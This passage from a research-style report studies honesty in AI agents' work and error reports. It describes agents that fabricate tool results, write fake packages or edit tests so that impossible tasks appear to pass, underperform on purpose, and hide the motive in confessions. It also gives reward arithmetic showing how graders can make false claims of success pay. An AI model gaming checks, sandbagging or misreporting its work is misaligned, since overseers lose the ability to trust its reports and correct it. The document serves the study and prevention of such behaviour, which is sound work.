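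Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, call a report dishonest only if it explicitly contradicts what the model judged to be true when it wrote the report, so a false report is not always dishonest. Suppose an agent reports that all tests passed, but the log shows that one failed. If the agent's reasoning just before the report notes the failed test, the report is dishonest. If the harness had cut the failed result from the context, the agent may have faithfully reported a mistaken judgment, and the developer should repair the harness.

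This test needs the model's original reasoning, which many companies don't release and which can be incomplete. Xiao and colleagues call the result inconclusive when there isn't enough evidence of the model's judgment. Experiments that change one condition at a time are often a more practical way to find the cause.

### Tools that fail without saying so

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) tested what a model tells the user when a tool returns nothing usable. Its 1,024 questions were about data in fictional company systems, such as the balance of a particular account. The model had to call a tool to get each answer, and the tool failed on every attempt. In two of the eight types of failure, the tool reported an error. In the other six, it returned the status "ok" with an unusable result, such as `#Zx!!` in place of a balance.

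A second model judged the responses and counted one as dishonest if the first model stated a value the tool had not supplied, or blamed a rule or restriction that did not exist. The main results cover 688 questions. They exclude the other 336, which were about information the tool was never meant to provide, because a model could truthfully say it had no access to that information.

The share of dishonest responses depended on the prompt. It was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with one that included an instruction to base the answer on the tool's result. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, it was 24.7%, although the researchers ran that test slightly differently. They also read the standard prompts of nine such toolkits and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

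The type of failure mattered more than the prompt.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses, neutral prompt | Dishonest responses, prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" with a redacted value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| "ok" with a corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| "ok" with outdated data | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| "ok" without the requested field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| "ok" with an empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
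| "ok" with the result cut off | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

When the tool reported an error, the model almost always told the user. Nearly all the dishonest responses came from failures that the model had to infer, so "dishonest" here doesn't imply that the model knew the tool had failed. The label also covers both inventing a balance of $4,182.30, which could mislead a user badly, and repeating `#Zx!!` as the balance, which would fool hardly anyone.

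Sethi and colleagues propose making silent failures visible by having the harness check each result and turn a redacted or empty value into an explicit error before the model sees it. They did not test this, but they did test a short addition to the prompt that told the model to start its answer with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` and listed what counts as a failure. This cut dishonest responses from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%).

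Two other instructions told the model to verify the tool's result but gave it no failure status to report. With these, 4.5% and 6.5% of responses were dishonest. The researchers conclude that a model needs a named alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the instruction that provided one also gave examples of failed results, which may have helped the model recognise them.

The same addition worked less well with the toolkits' own prompts, where it cut dishonest responses by 52% to 78%. But it gives the harness something to check automatically. More than 99% of the responses marked `FAILED` were honest reports. When a model left the status line out, it made up a value nearly half the time, so the harness can treat a missing line as a warning.

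Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the results can't show how often the added instruction would make a model report a failure when the tool had worked. Most of the results come from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, though three others responded similarly to the prompts. The judge came from the same model family, and one person checked only 30 of its verdicts. Each test was a single question, which is much simpler than a long job with many tool results.

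### Tasks that cannot be completed

An agent can also have clear evidence of a failure and still produce something that looks like success. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied agents that set up software projects so that their tests can run. Each project needed a package the agent could not obtain, for example because it was on a company server the agent could not reach. The correct response was to report that the setup was impossible. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests.

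Matter first used two existing set-up systems, Repo2Run and SetupX. Their agents usually wrote the fake package, and the systems recorded most of these runs as successes. In a modified version of a real project, the SetupX agent lacked a secret key, so it invented one and changed the test's expected value to match.

Forbidding fake packages helped only a little. Matter added a rule to the SetupX prompt that banned them and told the agent to report that the environment could not be configured. Agents still wrote fake packages in 15 of 24 runs, compared with 16 of 16 without the rule. Some mentioned the rule in their reasoning and broke it in the same step. One described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". This agent had already established that the real package was unavailable, so better error messages would not have helped it.

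In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents a tool for reporting defects while they were still working. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty tests, such as ones that rejected valid solutions. Gomez counted hard-coding the expected answers or editing the tests as cheating.

| What the agent received | Runs with cheating |
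|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| A reporting tool | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

The agents solved 52.5% of the problems with the policy and the reporting tool, and 50.6% with neither, so they didn't use the tool as an excuse to give up. Of the reports they filed, 99.4% identified a real defect. Six models stopped cheating completely when given both the policy and the tool, and all the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models. Gomez left out six other models that had rarely cheated in a first test, so these rates don't describe models in general.

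Matter then tested these remedies on a simple set-up agent built for the purpose. The table shows how many of 16 runs on impossible projects ended with passing tests, which means the agent cheated.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| Gomez's reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Gomez's policy | 16 | 16 |
| Gomez's policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
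| Policy with a ban on replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| Policy with the ban, and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct instruction to stop and explain, with the ban | 3 | 0 |
| Direct instruction and reporting tool; a report ends the run | 0 | 0 |

When Matter added only the reporting tool, neither model ever used it. The tool's list of problems had no category for a missing package, and the original policy banned "mock or fake data" without mentioning packages. Naming the exact behaviour made a large difference, especially when the models also had the tool.

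An agent that doesn't cheat may still fail to report. With the direct instruction alone, Qwen3.5-Plus cheated in only 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until the 60-step limit. When reporting automatically ended the run, the model reported the failure in 15 of 16 runs. Matter did not test the same combination without the automatic stop, so it is unknown how much the stop itself contributed.

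This remedy needed further changes to work in the two existing systems. In SetupX, agents still cheated in 7 of 16 runs when they had to request a report in the system's usual text format, but in none when reporting was a tool call like every other action. In Repo2Run, agents still cheated in 13 of 16 runs with tool calls alone. The number fell to zero only after Matter replaced the original prompt and removed the reminder to make the tests pass that followed every step. Repeated prompting for success can evidently cancel out an instruction to report failure.

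As a control, Matter included a project that agents could set up properly. They succeeded every time, and none falsely reported a problem. But the study's main tests cover only two models and two impossible projects, and it counts a run as cheating even if the agent openly described the fake package in its final message. It therefore measures whether agents stop and report a failure, which is related to honesty in work reports but not the same.

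### When a false claim pays

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose an agent has failed a task and has to write its report. The grader gives 1 for an accepted claim of success and 0 for an honest report of failure. If it accepts a false claim 70% of the time, the false claim earns an average of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

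Training will then favour false claims, even though nobody intended it. If the grader deducts a penalty L whenever it catches a false claim, the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3L. Honesty pays only if this is below 0, so

L > 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33.

The penalty for a caught lie would have to be more than twice the reward for success. More generally, let q be the chance that the grader accepts a false claim and h the reward for an honest report of failure. Honesty pays if

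h > q − (1 − q)L.

A developer can therefore raise the penalty, pay for honest reports, or improve the grader.

| Grader accepts a false claim | Penalty L | A false claim earns | An honest report earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 70% of the time | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 70% of the time | 3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 70% of the time | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 40% of the time | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

Large penalties for false claims of success also affect agents that honestly believed they had succeeded. Large rewards for honestly reporting failure reduce the incentive to try. If success earns 1 and an honestly reported failure earns h, an honest agent with probability p of solving a task has an expected reward of p + (1 − p)h if it tries and h if it gives up at once, a difference of p(1 − h). On a task it solves 20% of the time, that difference is 0.2 when h is 0 but only 0.02 when h is 0.9. If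 training also penalises long runs, giving up could earn more reward than trying.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar incentive in actual training runs. In one task, a model had to say whether a program was correct. It earned b for answering "correct", which nobody checked. For answering "buggy", it earned r, but only if it gave an input that made the program fail. If a share p of its attempts to give such an input succeed, honesty on buggy programs should survive when p · r > b, or

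pr / b > 1.

One of the code models succeeded 73.5% of the time before this training. The formula predicts that the reward for a proven bug must be more than 1 / 0.735 = 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

The prediction held up well across seven set-ups that included logic problems, programs and school maths. No run with pr / b above 1 ended with the model bluffing most of the time. Runs below 1 usually did, although some just below it avoided this because the model got better at proving bugs before bluffing became too common. Starting with a high reward for honesty and cutting it later also helped. On one logic task, this kept a model at least 67% honest at a reward level where its honesty otherwise fell to between 4% and 15%.

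Rewarding the models too heavily for finding bugs made them worse. At pr / b = 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct. An agent rewarded too heavily for reporting failures might similarly report failures that didn't happen.

The experiments also help to separate bad incentives from ignorance, because they show that training can produce false claims in a model that still represents the truth. After one model had learned to bluff on the logic task, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity. The models were small, most with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks were much simpler than writing an agent's work report.

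OpenAI has begun to change such incentives in its own training. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### How confessions work

A grader that scores a whole answer has to balance honesty against the other qualities it rewards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train honesty separately, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

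1. The model gives its main answer. A reward scores it for correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities, as usual.
2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, both stated and implied, says whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgment calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. It checks whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the doubts included.
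4. Training applies this score only to the confession. Admitting a broken instruction does not lower the reward for the main answer, and a good confession does not raise it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the real counts were different. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to alternate the lengths and had failed.

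OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. There are four possible outcomes, because the model either follows its instructions or doesn't, and either confesses to a violation or doesn't. The headline figure is the false-negative rate, which averaged 4.4% across the tests. It is the probability that the model breaks an instruction and then does not confess,

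P(violation and no confession) = 4.4%.

This is easy to mistake for the share of violations that the model leaves out, which is

P(no confession | violation) = P(violation and no confession) / P(violation).

A user can't judge from the 4.4% false-negative rate alone how far to trust a confession that reports no problems. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of runs, that rate would mean it failed to confess 11% of its violations. If it broke them in only 10% of runs, it would have failed to confess 44%. (Both violation rates are invented.)

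### Why a model might confess

The reward model that scores confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier than fooling it. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution passes 10% of the time, while cheating gets past the grader 50% of the time, so training favours cheating. In the confession, a false denial may also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can instead point to the line where it cheated. If the reward model accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a false one.

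OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both the main answer and the confession. The task was again to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool it in the main answer, so the judge missed more and more violations. Over the same period the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations. This supports the argument in a case where the violation is easy to point out, but many of an agent's mistakes are harder to demonstrate than a wrong word count.

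The January 2026 follow-up by Barak and colleagues used a somewhat improved version of the method to compare confessions before and after training. The comparison matters because a developer could ask an untrained model to confess. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, since the untrained model already rarely confessed falsely. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name the instruction it had broken, whereas the untrained model more often said it was unsure.

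In one test, however, the model was less likely to give a full confession after training. It had a reason to do badly on purpose in this test because, according to the prompt, OpenAI would not release a model that scored above 50%. When the model didn't fully confess, it usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

The researchers also gave confessions to a monitoring model that normally reads a model's written reasoning. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, and in some it did better. The researchers regard the two as complementary, partly because confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

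### Later models and other methods

OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to use confessions on a larger scale. Its newer models report their work more accurately, but it is unclear whether confessions contributed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and failed to mention that a search tool was unavailable ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke misleading reports and ran both tests without the standard prompt that discourages such reports in its products. It attributes Astra's better alignment to changes in the training data and in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. Its account of that training does not mention confessions.

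The same card reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. If this trend continues, developers will need other ways to learn about misbehaviour. Confessions could be one, but developers would first have to show that confessions from such a model are still accurate.

Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used examples to train a model to admit factual errors in its answers to simple questions, then tested whether it would also admit to a secret objective when asked. The trained model's answers let the researchers detect hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model, which lied under the same questioning. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective. This is encouraging because the training examples had nothing to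 do with secret objectives. But a secret objective is written in the agent's instructions, whereas an agent that dropped the wrong column may have no record that this was a mistake.

Both methods train the model that does the work, which could in theory make it worse at its main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on to the model to report honestly. The add-on is off while the model works and on for the report, so training it cannot change how the model does its main task.

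### Objections to confessions

A model cannot confess to a mistake it doesn't know about. OpenAI accepts this limit and found that nearly all missed confessions came from unclear instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. The limit is serious because agents fail to acknowledge more than a third of their first mistakes. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have better access to its own earlier processing than an outside monitor, but they have not yet measured how much this helps. For unnoticed mistakes, giving agents clearer error signals and checking their reports against the record, as FaithDetector does, are more promising.

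The argument that honesty is easy is also stronger for admissions than for denials. A judge can check a specific admission by looking at the step it names, but verifying a confession that reports no problems can be as hard as checking the whole job. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

Another weakness is that a confession comes after the main answer. In the shop, it would have come after the 300 unwanted emails. Barak and colleagues agree that confessions report bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Gomez's reporting tool works earlier, when the agent meets the problem and can still choose what to do. A harness could also ask for a confession before releasing emails from an outbox, although none of these studies tried this.

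Even a timely confession helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI found that models sometimes admitted in the confession what they had hidden in the main answer. The shop's owner will see only the main answer, "Migration complete", unless the harness requests the confession and shows it to them.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model keeps its reward for cheating. The table shows the average combined reward for the main answer and the confession in the earlier programming task, assuming the judge accepts an honest confession 80% of the time.

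| | Honest attempt, honest confession | Cheat and admit it | Cheat and deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An admission leaves the main reward alone | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| An admission cancels the main reward | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

If an admission cancelled the main reward, the model would do best to cheat and deny it. OpenAI therefore keeps admissions from affecting that reward, so that the model does best by admitting the cheat. But cheating earns more reward than an honest attempt in both rows, so confessions don't remove the incentive to cheat. To remove it, developers have to use the confessions to find out how the model fooled the grader, then fix the grader.

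## What a good error report says, and when to send it

An agent can admit a mistake but still bury the useful facts under apologies, or report them too late for anyone to act. Companies that train agents have published rules relevant to both problems.

### What developers ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its models. The document says Claude should take ownership of its mistakes, but without "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". It also lists habits that make a model annoying and less useful, such as adding needless caveats and checking in too often during simple jobs. If Claude does only part of a job, it should say so. If it can't find a real fix for failing code, it should tell the user instead of forcing the tests to pass.

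An agent can find it hard to disclose gaps while limiting caveats, because every gap it discloses is also a caveat. One workable test for including a sentence is whether the reader might act differently after reading it. "300 customers received an email they had refused" passes this test. "There may be other issues I am not aware of" fails because it is true of every job and the reader can't act on it.

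OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that an agent and its user should share an understanding of which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause. If the agent can't finish the job within those limits, it should tell the user and ask for approval. Before an irreversible step, the document suggests precautions such as backing up the current state, doing a trial run, and recording what the agent did and how to reverse it. That record can then form part of an error report if something goes wrong. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, and the agent offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back.

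These details come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes list no change to the rules on side effects.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The agent then has to report what it left undone and which rule prevented it from finishing. Otherwise, the user may assume it wasn't capable of the task and try again with a stronger model.

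All three documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its rules, and Microsoft had not used its draft in training. Smyth and colleagues found overclaims in both Claude and GPT models, which shows how far actual behaviour can be from what is intended.

### What the report should contain

A person who has to deal with a mistake needs six pieces of information, and the agent can usually support each with a command result or a file.

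| Part of the report | What the reader needs to know | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Which action went wrong, and when | The command and its output |
| What is affected | Which data, services and people | A list or count from a query |
| What is still at risk | What could get worse if nobody acts | A schedule, or a job that is still running |
| What has been undone | What the agent restored, and from which copy | A comparison with that copy |
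| What is unknown | What the agent could not check, and who could | The check that failed or that the agent could not run |
| What the person must decide | The choice, the deadline and what happens without an answer | The rule or permission that leaves the choice to a person |

The evidence in an error report has to support what the report claims. A restore command finishing without an error shows that the command ran, but not that the data is back. Comparing the restored rows with the backup gives better evidence. The agent should also note when it made the comparison, because a live database keeps changing.

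Naming the evidence also makes a report easier to check. The reader can open one file instead of reading a 200-step trajectory, and a model checking the report has less to search through. The agent can still name the wrong file or misread the right one, so the reader should open the file whenever an important decision depends on it.

People who run large software services have long written reports like this. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes the "postmortem", a written record of an incident, its impact, what engineers did about it, its causes and the follow-up work to prevent a recurrence. Its sample postmortem also lists where the team got lucky. This heading is useful for agents too, because an agent that recovered from a mistake using a recent backup may have only an older one next time.

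An agent's first report shouldn't wait for a full account of the causes. It is like the status updates that engineers send while a service is still down. In the fictional shop, the owner needs to know about the 300 emails today. After the emergency, the team can investigate in a postmortem why an agent could drop a column in a live database. A person should probably lead that investigation, since the agent can't see who granted its permissions or why.

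Google's postmortems are also "blameless", meaning that they look for the conditions that allowed a mistake and don't single out a person for punishment. This is mainly because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Whether something similar holds for an agent depends on its training, as the arithmetic of rewards for false claims showed. But blameless writing also helps directly with agents' mistakes, because describing a missing permission check suggests a repair in a way that describing the agent's carelessness does not.

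### A bad report and a better one

Suppose the agent in the shop has restored the `opt_out` column from a backup and now writes to the owner:

> I am deeply sorry. I have made a catastrophic and inexcusable mistake, and I take full responsibility for it. You trusted me with your customers' data and I let you down. While working on the migration, I panicked and acted carelessly, and as a result some customer data was affected. This was a complete failure of judgment on my part. As soon as I realised what I had done, I worked hard to put things right, and I am pleased to say that everything has now been fully restored. Unfortunately, it is possible that some customers may have received an email that they might not have wanted. There may also be other effects that I am not aware of. I should have been far more careful, and I promise that nothing like this will ever happen again. Once again,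 I sincerely apologise for the distress I have caused. Please let me know if there is anything else I can do!

The owner learns from this that something happened to some data and that it is now fine. A better report is a little over half as long:

> Today's 10:43 email went to 300 customers who had refused marketing, because I had deleted the `opt_out` column a minute earlier (`migration.log`, line 212). I'm sorry. I restored the column from the 02:00 backup, and its values match that copy (`restore_check.txt`). Anyone who opted out between 02:00 and 10:42 may be marked as accepting marketing. The web form's log would show those opt-outs, but I can't open it. Before Thursday's mailing, could you decide whether to write to the 300 customers (`affected.csv`) and have someone check that log? I have not contacted the customers.

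| In the long report | In the short report | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with an apology | Opens with the harm | The owner may read only the first line |
| "Some customer data was affected" | Names the column and the time | The owner can look it up |
| "I panicked and acted carelessly" | Left out | Nothing in the log can confirm it, and it doesn't help with the repair |
| "Everything has now been fully restored" | Names the copy, the check and the possible gap | The claim was false, because recent opt-outs may be missing and the emails are still out |
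| "Some customers may have received an email" | "300 customers... received" | The agent could count them, so the hedge hid a known fact |
| "Other effects that I am not aware of" | Names one unknown and the log that would settle it | Somebody can now settle it |
| Promises that it will never happen again | Left out | The agent may start its next job without any record of the promise |
| "Anything else I can do" | Two requests with a deadline | The owner knows what to do and by when |

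The owner can do more than the agent to prevent a repeat, for example by removing the agent's permission to drop columns. A report could suggest this in one more sentence. A long list of preventive measures would be less useful, because the owner has to deal with Thursday's mailing first.

### When to interrupt

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who deploy agents often must either let the agent run and hear about the result at the end or approve every step. An agent that can choose when to report a problem gives them an option in between.

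| When to report | Suitable cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt now | The harm is growing, or a chance to limit it will pass before the run ends | Unwanted emails are still going out |
| Mention at the end | Something has a lasting effect or needs a decision, but waiting does no further harm | A restored column may lack the latest changes |
| Only log | The problem stayed inside the agent's own new work, and a check confirmed the repair | A typing error broke a new script until the agent fixed it |

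For the cases in the middle, a rough calculation can help. Let p be the probability that the problem is real, v the harm per hour that a person could prevent by knowing about it, w the hours until the agent's final report, and c the cost of an interruption. Interrupting pays if

p · v · w > c.

After the shop's 300 emails have gone out, knowing the cause would still help the owner answer complaints. Suppose each hour of earlier notice saves €20, an interruption costs €10, and the agent is certain about the problem. The agent should then interrupt if its final report is more than 10 / 20 = 0.5 hours away. It can wait if it has ten minutes of work left, but should write at once if it has six hours left.

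Harm often builds up unevenly, though the calculation assumes a steady rate. If the next mailing goes out at six o'clock, the report has to arrive early enough for somebody to stop the mailing. After a deletion, every further write to the disk can destroy data that could still have been recovered. In such cases the deadline matters more than the average harm per hour.

The agent's first message can give the known facts and name what it is still checking, with a follow-up later. Waiting to report until the repair is finished is risky, because the agent may run out of turns first. If the person doesn't answer, the agent should stop whatever is causing the harm, provided its permissions allow this, and leave riskier repairs alone.

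Interruptions become less useful when there are too many of them. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite older research on automation that similarly found that people who check a machine's recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny, and that the better the machine performs, the less prepared they are to take over. A harness can reduce the number of interruptions by combining related problems in one message and sending an update only when the facts or the required decision have changed.

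The user may also be the wrong person to alert, or not the only one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified 695 incidents from two public databases, and in some of those where the agent led the work, the harm reached people who had never used it. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a required two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The service's customers had no contact with the agent, so a report to the engineer who started the job would have helped them little unless the engineer passed it on. The agent's report should list the affected outsiders so that the company can contact them.

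### Mistakes the agent has already repaired

An agent that breaks something and fixes it within a minute may not need to tell anyone, just as a programmer who mistypes a command doesn't write to the manager. Agents make such slips constantly, and a report that listed them all would make any that matter hard to find. Askell and Carlsmith's warning about needless caveats applies here too.

There are also reasons to report a mistake the agent believes it has repaired. The agent has just been wrong about something, and it may be wrong about the repair too. The restored column in the shop looked complete but lacked that morning's opt-outs. People may also have acted on the bad data before the repair. And the same mistake can recur where no backup exists, which the owner is better able to prevent if the agent reports the first one.

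Google's engineers face the same choice, and *Site Reliability Engineering* recommends that teams agree in advance on which events trigger a postmortem. Common triggers include any data loss and any case in which an on-call engineer had to step in, for instance to roll back a release. Under these triggers, a rollback calls for a postmortem even when it succeeds.

A similar rule for agents could require an agent to mention a mistake, even one it has repaired, if the mistake changed something that existed before the run or that other people could have seen or used in the meantime. If the mistake affected only files the agent had just created, the log is enough. In the Astropy task, the agent with AgentRewind overwrote six files that it had been told to leave unchanged, then restored them. It should tell the project's owner about this in one line, but the typing error in the new script can stay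 in the log.

Disclosing mistakes in runs that still solve the task wouldn't make reports much longer. In the TRAVERSE data, 343 of the 2,518 runs contained a mistake and still ended with the task solved. If agents had disclosed the first mistake in each of those runs, about one report in seven would have gained a line. The count excludes harmless slips, following Rahman and colleagues' strict definition, and longer runs would probably contain more mistakes.

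If the agent isn't sure whether anyone used the data in the meantime, it should report the mistake, because it has no way to find out and the owner can often answer in a few seconds.

### Apologies, explanations and trust

The short report to the shop's owner contains a single two-word apology. Experiments on trust in automated systems give some guidance on whether it needs more of an apology, though most used robots or simple decision aids rather than agents that write work reports.

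Timing seems to matter for apologies as well. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had 319 people follow a robot guide through a simulated office, where it made a mistake, and then let them choose whether to follow it in an emergency evacuation. The robot apologised, promised to do better or gave a further reason to trust it. Each approach could restore trust when the robot used it while asking the person to follow it again, but none worked immediately after the mistake. For an agent, the equivalent moment may be its next request for approval. If it dropped the wrong column last week, mentioning that in the new request would help the owner more than last week's report did.

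Repeated mistakes are harder to make up for. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a simulated robot that made several mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects, and denials did worst. This is mild evidence that a longer apology is wasted effort, because the type of response mattered less than the continued mistakes.

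The best wording for restoring trust may also depend on how human the system seems. Kim and Song (2021), in *How Should Intelligent Agents Apologize to Restore Trust?*, had 193 people make 40 investment choices with advice from an AI. After bad advice, trust recovered better if an AI that seemed human-like blamed itself, or if one that seemed machine-like blamed outside circumstances. A developer who cared only about trust could therefore have the system give whichever explanation restores it best, even if that explanation is false.

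An error report should let the reader judge how much to rely on the work. A good one will sometimes lower trust, because users can trust a system too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. People who saw the aid make errors came to distrust it, even when it was reliable, unless they were told why it might err. Those who were told trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. A plausible explanation of a mistake can therefore raise trust without improving the system.

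### Models stuck in self-criticism

A model can also apologize too much. In August 2025, users shared transcripts in which Google's Gemini failed to fix a programming problem and then called itself a disgrace dozens of times. Logan Kilpatrick, who worked on Gemini at Google, described the behavior as an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was trying to fix.

The transcripts don't show that the model was distressed, because models learn from writing that includes this kind of self-criticism, and a model that has written one self-critical sentence is more likely to write another. The practical damage is clearer. The repeated sentences use up space and time that the agent needs for the repair, and they contain nothing about the state of the code. A loop detector that compares tool calls won't catch them, because the agent isn't calling any tools.

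Askell and Carlsmith argue that fear of failure would also make a model's decisions worse, as it often does with people. They rely on this analogy and don't offer an experiment to support it. But even milder self-criticism can mislead a reader, without the agent getting stuck in a loop. Replit's agent, for example, wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but its user later recovered the work. An exact description of the damage is more useful than severe language about the agent.

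### What an agent's explanation is worth

After an accident, most people ask the agent why it did what it did. The answer usually mixes claims that differ in reliability. "I ran the command at 10:42" is about an action, and "The file I read at step 9 describes the column as a duplicate" is about what was in the context. Readers can check the first in the log and the second in the trajectory. "I deleted the column because I trusted the comment" is about a cause, and it may be a guess even when the other two claims are accurate.

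Xiao and colleagues therefore don't count a later explanation as direct evidence of what a model judged at the time. The model may have revised its judgment since then. It also writes its answer from a context that now includes the error message, the owner's complaint and perhaps an angry question. A question such as "Why did you ignore my instructions?" already contains part of the explanation, and the falsely accused agents described earlier show that a model may accept such a premise even when it is untrue.

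Models can describe their own workings wrongly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it instead described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. Askell and Carlsmith also mention that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports are accurate.

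Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, because later questions can't have influenced it, but it can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. The reasoning can also mislead. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Cohere in which a Qwen model tried to upload data to an outside server, although its reasoning had described answering without any tool calls.

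An explanation is still useful as a suggestion of what to test. If the agent blames the misleading comment, a developer can restore a checkpoint from before step 12 in an isolated copy of the system, then run the agent ten times with the comment and ten times without it. If the agent drops the column nine times with the comment and once without it, the comment clearly contributed. If it drops the column nine times in both cases, the explanation was wrong, and deleting the comment would not have helped.

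Until someone runs such a test, the report should keep the suspected cause separate from the facts. The shop's agent could write, "At step 9 I read a comment that calls `opt_out` a duplicate. This may be why I deleted it, but I haven't tested that." The owner can then correct the comment, which is worth doing anyway, without assuming it will prevent another deletion.
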